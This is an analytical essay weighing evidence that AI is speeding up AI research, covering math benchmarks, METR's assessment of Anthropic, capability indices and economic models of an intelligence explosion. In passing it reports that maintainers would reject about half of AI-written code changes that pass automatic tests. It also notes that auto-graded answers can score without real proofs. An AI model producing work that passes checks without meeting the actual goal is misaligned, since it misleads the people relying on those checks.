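AI systems have made some of their most striking progress in mathematics, where people can state a goal exactly and check the result. Companies can also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, because a program can grade millions of attempts. Such training is harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

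Between 2024 and 2025, AI systems came to need less human help and less time to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

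Scores on harder tests also rose. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2025. The hardest part of the set, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, and the best model solved about 5 percent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved.

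Epoch, which runs FrontierMath, found errors in 42 percent of the problems and had to correct them. Even in mathematics, then, the answer key may be wrong. A program checks FrontierMath answers against the key, so a model can also score well without producing a proof that would satisfy a mathematician.

Research mathematics is a stricter test, since nobody knows the answer in advance. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez writes that in 2026 AI helped settle a problem that had been open for 87 years, which she gives as an example of two years' progress in one. The result is impressive, but a single solved problem can't establish a rate of progress, and "helped" could mean anything from doing a minor calculation to supplying the main idea.

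Gebru and Bender (2026), in *「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, argue that experts who examined that summer's mathematical results found them less novel than they had looked. A proof can be correct without being new, for instance if it combines steps that specialists already knew. Computers can check correctness more easily than novelty. A mathematician can write a proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks whether every step follows from the rules. This check is extremely reliable, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, and Lean can't check whether the theorem is original or worth proving.

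These results are evidence that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. They are weaker evidence about how well the models can do AI research. Some of that research can be checked quickly, as mathematics can, for example by testing whether a program trains a model faster without making it worse. But Lean can't verify an experiment, and finding out whether an idea works may take weeks of computer time.

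A model can also solve hard problems and still have poor judgment. The AI commentator Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted it to do.

### Do readers take too much from the trend?

*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 article on the site Second Thoughts, complains that readers took METR's first study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years. The article argues that the study provides little evidence about whether that will happen and, if anything, is evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. Marcus makes a similar complaint but also blames METR. He praises the care taken in most of the technical paper but accuses METR of dropping the paper's qualifications on its blog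 and in tweets.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, warned that AI systems couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote assistant. It also said the connection between the measured growth and real-world impact was unclear. The post isn't to blame for readers who skipped these warnings.

Defenders of short forecasts reply that they rely on more than one chart. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Richard Hanania quotes a critic who says that METR's horizons, Epoch's capability index and a test called RE-Bench all show rapid exponential growth. Bengio and colleagues list further gains. For example, the best score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from about 75 to 85 percent between December 2024 and October 2025. METR has also found similar exponential trends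 outside software, although the horizons differ greatly between fields.

Progress on so many tests makes it very unlikely that the trend is a quirk of one of them. However, the measures overlap. METR takes some of its tasks from RE-Bench, and the capability index combines many benchmarks. The tests also tend to use questions with a definite answer, because those are the easiest to mark. If AI systems improve faster on such questions than on other work, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

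Amounts of progress are also hard to compare. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI ability has no good scale on which one unit always means the same improvement. A model that scores higher than another is probably better, but the scores don't show how much better. Similarly, the same improvement at chess can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured by rating or by the odds of winning. Human working time is easier to interpret than most test scores, but Fithian's results suggest that it stretches some parts of the scale. A straight line on METR's chart is therefore good evidence of steady growth in task length, but much weaker evidence of steady growth in intelligence.

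METR's trend has done better on its own scale than its critics might have expected. Extending the 196-day doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have predicted a horizon of about three and a half hours by February 2026. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the lower end of its interval was five. In the spring of 2025, Marcus quoted a bolder extrapolation, that within 12 months AI would "do a reasonable job" on most of the messiest cognitive tasks longer than an hour. About 18 months later, in October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed to complete more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

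## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

An AI agent that fails more than half its research tasks can still speed up research, because people can use it for the tasks it does well. Defenders of the intelligence explosion argue that AI is already speeding up research in this way. Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic. Cotra extrapolated from that study to superintelligence within a year.

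### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. (R&D is research and development.) Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks on it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, along with data on its computing power, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents. They also read internal surveys and held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics, METR explains in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data.

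Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They thought AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. They saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but their view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and they weren't confident in it.

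The doubling is an overall judgement. In the main measurement that METR could publish, Anthropic's scores on a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

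### The capability index

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It chooses these values so that the following formula matches the models' actual scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

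This is the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR fits to task lengths. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. If a is 0.1, ten more points of capability raise the score to 73 percent, the next ten to 88 percent and the next ten to 95 percent. Recent models get nearly full marks on old benchmarks, and old models score almost nothing on new ones. Epoch can still put them all on one scale because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks.

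The public version of the index shows no recent acceleration. Epoch AI finds that the best score by any company's public models has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. There are two main ways to reconcile this with METR's figure. Anthropic may have been behind and caught up, in which case its own scores would rise faster than the best score overall. Or the acceleration may be clearest in models that the public index doesn't include.

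METR's data gives some support to the second explanation. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document that describes the company's tests of the model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the view that there was a single jump in the spring, with Claude Mythos, and an unchanged rate otherwise. He writes that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for that view.

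But catching up could explain part of the increase, as Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* after the jump in the spring. METR itself lists the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster.

The slow start may be partly due to the timing of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released its first in September 2024 and Anthropic in February 2025, so Anthropic had none for 11 of the 19 months in METR's baseline. Epoch puts growth among non-reasoning models at only 6 points a year. A company that spent 11 months at 6 points a year and then eight months at 14 would average 9.4. If it then continued at 14, it would seem to have sped up by a factor of 1.5, even if AI had contributed nothing to its research. This example only illustrates how much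 the ratio can depend on the baseline chosen. Its factor falls short of 1.9, and it puts the change of pace in February 2025, whereas METR puts it in October.

METR acknowledges that the index also favours tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI similarly warned that an earlier acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Even in programming, passing a test isn't always enough. A summary in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

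METR also gives reasons it may have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work. Automating more of the research could also speed up progress again.

### How METR attributed the speed-up to AI

METR's researchers had expected that any large acceleration would need an unusual increase in some input to research. A company can't easily double its pace, because good ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on adding computing power. The researchers therefore looked for an input that had increased.

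They ruled out training compute as the cause of the speed-up with some confidence. Anthropic's training compute kept growing and contributing to progress, but its growth had not sped up. That answers another of Todd's suggestions, that Anthropic had made one unusually large increase in training compute which it could not repeat.

In its full analysis, METR estimates how much of the acceleration came from compute, data and algorithmic progress (better ways of building and training models). Algorithms can improve faster because AI helps researchers, but also because a company hires more people or happens on a good idea. To judge AI's part, METR used evidence including the interviews and surveys, which it found consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Infobae reports that METR estimates AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration but considers this number very uncertain.

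If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI would be responsible for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would then be working at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. So even if Anthropic's progress has doubled, it doesn't follow that AI alone has doubled it. (AI was already giving some help before October 2025, so a comparison with no AI at all would give a larger factor.)

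This attribution is reasonable but much weaker than an experiment. Nobody can observe Anthropic in the same year without AI, and its use of AI grew while many other things at the company changed. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since. The initial acceleration is therefore poor evidence of what AI can do for research, and the evidence that AI is responsible covers less than a year.

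### Can staff judge how much faster they work?

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In interviews and informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, that was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into them, and a company doesn't become 12 times faster just because its employees do. Suppose AI makes researchers 12 times faster at 55 percent of their work and no faster at the rest. Work that used to take 100 hours would now take about 50, with 5 spent on the first part and 45 on the rest, so researchers would be only about twice as fast overall. A 12-fold gain on part of the work could therefore be compatible with METR's overall estimate. People may also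 use AI for work they wouldn't have thought worth doing by hand, and the time that work would have taken them overstates its value.

Even careful workers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is a poor guide to 2026, but the programmers' mistake is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR later surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI of early 2026. METR's *Featured Research* reports that their median estimate of the increase in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, and adds that there are reasons to doubt even that.

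Code output is easier to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. (To merge code is to accept it into the company's shared software.) Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies a more than twofold increase in each researcher's output from coding agents alone. In a simple economic model of this kind, output grows as

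(increase in code)^s,

where s is the share of a researcher's work that consists of coding. If s is one third, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3), or twice the research. If s is one fifth, it gives only about 1.5 times.

Kwa assumes that AI-written code is no more verbose than code from before 2025 and that each line is worth as much, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. His conclusion is also about how much each researcher gets done, rather than how fast research progresses. A laboratory whose researchers can design twice as many experiments won't progress twice as fast if it has only enough computing power to run the same number as before.

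### What Anthropic removed

METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the missing material, but it acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

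Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His reasons are plausible, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence they apply to.

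METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports experts' concern that AI companies choose their own reviewers. Even so, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

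Zvi thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the published part. That may be right, since METR says the redacted material was among the most informative. But METR also says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A reader who trusts METR should adopt roughly its estimate, including the wide range, and has no good reason to go higher because of evidence that outsiders haven't seen.

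### Has the speed-up reached a factor of two?

According to Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026, AI had sped up the company's work significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

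The exact number matters under Anthropic's safety rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

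Other estimates earlier in the year were lower, though they didn't all measure the same thing. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 at OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring. The effect on research as a whole would be smaller. Zvi reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, gave at least 1.5, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7.

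The August statement is therefore out of date as a best estimate, and METR thinks the public report understated the acceleration even at the time. But nobody has shown that the factor is above two. METR's index figure is 1.9, with an interval that extends down to 1.5, and the range based on METR's judgment extends down to 1.3. The data can't separate 1.9 from 2.1, so it can't clearly show whether the company has crossed a safety threshold set at two. It also covers only a year, so a lasting twofold speed-up remains unproven.

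### How much of the research does AI do?

METR found that AI mostly speeds up Anthropic's research by assisting people. In its view, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, with no human involvement, would require much more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company has not reached that point and that reaching it isn't inevitable. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defined the term more loosely as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Recursive self-improvement is already under way by that definition, which a laboratory can meet while people still direct all the research.

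Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads," meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. By the company's ratings, that share rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Critics now cite the figure against the company, as Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and nothing else changed, research would go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, people with AI assistance would also have to do the other 74 percent about one and a half times as fast. That speedup seems modest compared with the staff's estimates, so the 26 percent figure is fairly consistent with METR's doubling. The calculation assumes that the share of work Claude leads is also the share of time it saves, which is doubtful if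 people spend long checking the results.

In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system can be very useful, but people still set the research priorities. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also measures the share of tasks that agents complete alone. This measure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 26 percent, because OpenAI counts successes on tasks of a given length, while Anthropic rates who leads the work.

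*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether AI could manage a whole research project. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days to work on the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the agents' papers and rejected both. When the team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

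Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could produce an acceptable paper half the time, both papers would fail a quarter of the time. With a success rate of 78 percent, both would fail about 5 percent of the time. The original authors had also thought hard about their questions, so they may have been strict judges. Leading conferences reject most papers by human researchers too, and Anthropic has released better models since July. The study is more useful for showing where the agents failed than for estimating how often they fail.

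It agrees with METR and the companies that AI could carry out engineering that someone had specified, but people still had to decide what was worth doing and whether the result was any good. Anthropic's measure suggests that this division is changing quickly, since the share of work that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. The test by Kirgis and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this trend will extend to whole research projects. Both could be right if Claude mostly leads well-specified work, but Anthropic's overall percentage doesn't show whether it does.

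### What readers concluded

Some readers drew much stronger conclusions than METR did. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as writing that the intelligence explosion seems likely to happen in 2027 "after all". Zvi writes that on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, with "no clear bottlenecks in the way". He adds that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear, but his summary still sounds firmer than METR's statement that it had seen no significant bottlenecks and might be missing some. Mother Jones also quotes a sceptic of the explosion who complained that METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

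Benjamin Todd was cautious in the spring, but in a later post that Zvi quotes, he extrapolates from Anthropic's ratings. He projects that Claude will lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

Todd's dates depend on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August reaches 100 percent in early 2028. An S-curve through the same points, the shape that often describes how a new technology spreads, passes 50 percent in October 2026 and reaches 99 percent around June 2027. His projection of near-full automation falls between the two end dates, so it is a reasonable reading of the numbers. But to extrapolate either curve to full automation, one has to assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than its shape allows, and that work Claude leads under supervision is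 on the way to needing no supervision.

### Why one doubling isn't a trend

If the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, it could follow any of several paths afterwards. In the table below, one unit is the progress the company made in a year at its old pace. I have rounded METR's estimate for the year to October 2026 to two units.

| What happens to the pace | Year to October 2027 | Year to October 2028 | Year to October 2029 | Three-year total |
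|---|---|---|---|---|
| It falls back to the old rate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| It stays at the new rate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| It doubles again every year | 4 | 8 | 16 | 28 |

All three rows are consistent with a single year at twice the old rate, but only the last row resembles an intelligence explosion. To tell them apart, METR would need to know whether the pace was still rising within that year. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen recently, and the published estimates rose from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 as Anthropic trained more models. But all three estimates fall within METR's interval, so the differences between them could be noise.

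Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024. That acceleration did not continue, and the public index kept rising at its September 2024 pace of 14 points a year. If the pace had increased by 90 percent a year from then on, it would have reached about 50 points a year by September 2026.

Defenders can reply that the two cases have different causes. The 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and a company can introduce a new method only once. If AI assistance caused the recent speed-up, then better models should give better assistance, and the pace should rise again. The last row of the table therefore deserves more weight than it would if an ordinary improvement had caused the speed-up. But this argument depends on METR's attribution of the speed-up to AI, which is less certain than the speed-up itself.

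Each further doubling would also require AI to take over more of the work. Suppose AI doubled the pace by doing half of the research instantly, while people did the other half at their usual speed. To double the pace again, it would have to do three-quarters of the research, and a third doubling would require seven-eighths. Each time, AI would have to take over half of the work people still do, and the tasks left to people will tend to be the ones AI does worst.

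## Would the speed-up sustain itself?

As AI takes over more of AI research, the research tools improve, but the problems also get harder, because researchers have already made the easier improvements. Progress accelerates only if the tools improve faster than the problems get harder. Defenders and critics of the intelligence explosion both compare the two effects using versions of a simple model from economics, and they disagree mainly about the numbers to put in.

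### The growth model

Let A be software efficiency, or how much AI performance developers get from a given amount of computing power, and let E be research effort. The model is

growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists often expect a lower value, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the research team stays the same size, each doubling of A takes about 41 percent longer than the last.

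Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Effort then rises in proportion to A, and the model becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β).

Growth accelerates only if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are greater than 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that r also describes ordinary human research. If software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, r is 1, and if efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

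With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, r is 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes about 7 percent less time. Counting in units of the first doubling time, the total is

1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15.

In theory, then, infinitely many doublings fit into 15 times the first doubling time. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last, so the total time has no limit.

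| Doublings | Increase in efficiency | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32-fold | 4.4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | About a thousandfold | 7.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 20 | About a millionfold | 11.2 | 20 | 41.8 |
| 43 | About ten-trillionfold | 14.2 | 43 | 261 |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that software could improve by about 13 orders of magnitude before it reached effective physical limits, which matches the last row. If the first doubling took three months, that improvement would take about three and a half years at an r of 1.2 and 65 years at an r of 0.8.

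The difference is much smaller over the first few doublings. With the same three-month start, even an r of 0.8 gives a thousandfold improvement in three and a half years. That would be very fast, though not an explosion by the model's standard. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If so, progress would jump to a faster pace whatever the value of r, which determines only what happens afterwards.

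The model lets doubling times shrink towards zero, which can't happen in practice because developers have to train and test each new system before it can contribute to the next one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore argues that infinite growth in a finite time is harder to reach than models borrowed from economics suggest. Suppose that in the r = 1.2 case no doubling can take less than a month. After 16 doublings, growth stops accelerating and settles at one doubling a month. Growth then never becomes infinite, but the time needed for 43 doublings rises only from three and a half years to just under five.

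### What past research shows about r

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). For each field, they compared the growth rate of an output, such as the number of transistors on a chip, with the effective number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing research spending by the pay of skilled workers. The eighteenfold rise in chip research between 1971 and 2014, which Thorstad cites against an intelligence explosion, comes from their paper.

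But the same figures give a high value of r. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled between 21 and 22 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled only 4.2 times, which makes r about 5. Falling research productivity means only that each doubling takes more effort than the last, or that β is above zero. An explosion requires the gains to be large compared with the extra effort. For the whole US economy, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply an r of only about one third. Returns to research therefore vary widely between fields, and neither figure establishes the value of r for AI software.

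Researchers estimate r for software by measuring how much less computing power a program needs to match an earlier program's performance, and comparing that with the growth in research effort. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI used this method to estimate r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition, with wide uncertainty. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought (2025) used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a central value of 1.2. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 58 percent. This is consistent with Forethought's judgement that a software explosion is more likely than not to accelerate.

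Small choices about how to measure research effort can move such estimates across the threshold. Suppose software efficiency doubled ten times in a decade. An economist who counts research-paper authors might find that effort doubled eight times, which gives an r of 1.25. Another who also counts the computing power used in experiments might find that effort doubled 12 times over the same decade, which gives an r of 0.83.

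Estimates of this kind measure only training efficiency, but a new method might also make models cheaper to run or better at research. Including these gains would raise r. On the other hand, AI companies' spending on experiments has grown very quickly, and if that spending produced much of the past progress, researchers contributed less than one would infer from their numbers.

More recent work has not narrowed the range much. Smith's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a model by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but as the chip figures show, it doesn't rule one out.

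### Can AI researchers do without more computing power?

In the basic model, research effort consists only of labour. But AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips. A company could suddenly have a thousand times as many researchers and still have the same number of chips. The speed-up in its research would then depend on how well labour can replace computing power.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A low value means that the two inputs work like a recipe, in which extra flour is useless without more eggs. If computing power (K) and labour (L) both start at 1 and matter equally, research effort is

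E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows what happens if labour increases but computing power doesn't.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | Unlimited |

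In the first row, AI researchers could at most double the company's research effort, no matter how many there were. In the last row, they could multiply it hundreds of times.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version of the model, labour could easily replace computing power, but it could hardly do so at all in a version where researchers had to run their experiments on AI models close in size to the largest ones.

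The dispute is partly about how large researchers' experiments need to be. Defenders can point out that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that a more skilled researcher learns more from each one. If results on small models reliably predict results on large ones, a fixed stock of chips can support many more experiments every year. If they don't, the necessary experiments take more compute with each generation of larger models, and the gains from better software go toward meeting that need.

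Dwarkesh Patel, an interviewer whom Smith quotes, expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much work a week as a human, by working ten times as fast and never stopping. Fifty times the labour would double research effort in the first row of the table and multiply it by 16 in the last, so Patel's estimate is not enough to forecast the pace of progress, even if it is right.

OpenAI's evidence suggests that computing power already matters a great deal. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, the company warned in September that how quickly it can run experiments may increasingly depend on the supply of computing power as well as the ability of its agents. In November, OpenAI asked researchers in separate questions how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep the best coding agents for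 three months. The median answers were 30 percent of the computing power and 40 percent of the staff.

These answers give a rough idea of how much the agents add to output. If σ is 1 but the two inputs can have different weights, losing 30 percent of the chips and losing 40 percent of the staff reduce output equally when computing power has a weight of about 0.59 and labour 0.41. Either loss would cut output by 19 percent, so keeping the agents would raise it by about 23 percent. Opinions about a hypothetical trade are weak evidence, especially about a thousandfold increase in labour, because the trade involves only modest losses. But 23 percent is far less than one might guess from the amount of work researchers hand to agents.

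METR examined the possible bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no sign that computing power would stop progress within a year. But Zvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't use it to settle the dispute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports another objection, that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing power that is growing even faster. METR's finding that growth in training compute had not sped up answers part of this objection. But the explosion in the basic model requires progress to continue on a fixed stock of chips, and the finding doesn't show how much of Anthropic's progress would have done so.

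Companies can also buy more chips. In the r = 0.8 case, growth would start to accelerate if every doubling of software efficiency led to at least 19 percent more computing power, assuming this raised research effort in proportion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models similar feedback, with research in one field helping research in others and higher output paying for more research. Forethought similarly argues that if the software loop is too weak, better chip designs and more chip factories could still produce an explosion. These loops take longer, though, because they require building factories.

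### Naam's calculation

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, Naam estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. He expects AI systems to do research autonomously at some point but doubts that this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

We can think of a loop's strength as the ratio of each gain to the one before it. At a strength of 0.2, a 10 percent improvement leads to another 2 percent, then another 0.4 percent, and so on, for a total of 12.5 percent. At a strength of 1, each gain leads to another just as large, so the gains continue indefinitely. If the loop needs to be five to ten times stronger to reach that point, its present strength is between 0.1 and 0.2.

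Naam presents evidence that gains shrink as they pass from one stage of research to the next. He cites OpenAI's figures in the copy of *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* on his own site. Researchers each used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), engineers shipped about seven times as much code, and researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments as in 2025. If the same relation held, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens.

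That calculation exaggerates the problem, because the median researcher used coding agents only sparingly at the start of the year. Even a very large proportional increase from such a low starting point is weak evidence of what further use would add. A shortage of chips may also have held down the number of experiments, and the count doesn't show whether they became more informative. Naam acknowledges that the figures don't come from a controlled experiment and that 1.6 times as many experiments need not mean 1.6 times as much progress.

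He has better evidence for the last stage, from productivity to progress. Anthropic's technical staff estimated in the spring that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company thought that doubling its overall rate of progress this way would take roughly ten times as much. If a 40-fold increase in productivity doubles progress, then

progress = productivity^0.19,

and a fourfold increase speeds up progress by only 30 percent.

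The METR study offers a partial check on this rule. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable model reported a 12-fold increase in productivity, for which the rule predicts 1.6 times the progress. METR's findings imply that AI had made Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement may be partly luck, since METR gave the productivity reports very little weight. But it suggests that Anthropic's rule about diminishing returns was reasonable, and that the change over the summer was in how much staff thought AI helped them.

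Critics of Naam can also reply that running more agents would strengthen the loop. Naam answered this in October in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* In Forethought's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour multiplies the rate of software improvement by about 2.6, so their λ is about 1.4. Naam finds much smaller benefits from running agents in parallel in the experiments he reviews. On hard problems, the gains often shrink with each tenfold increase in the number of agents and may stop altogether.

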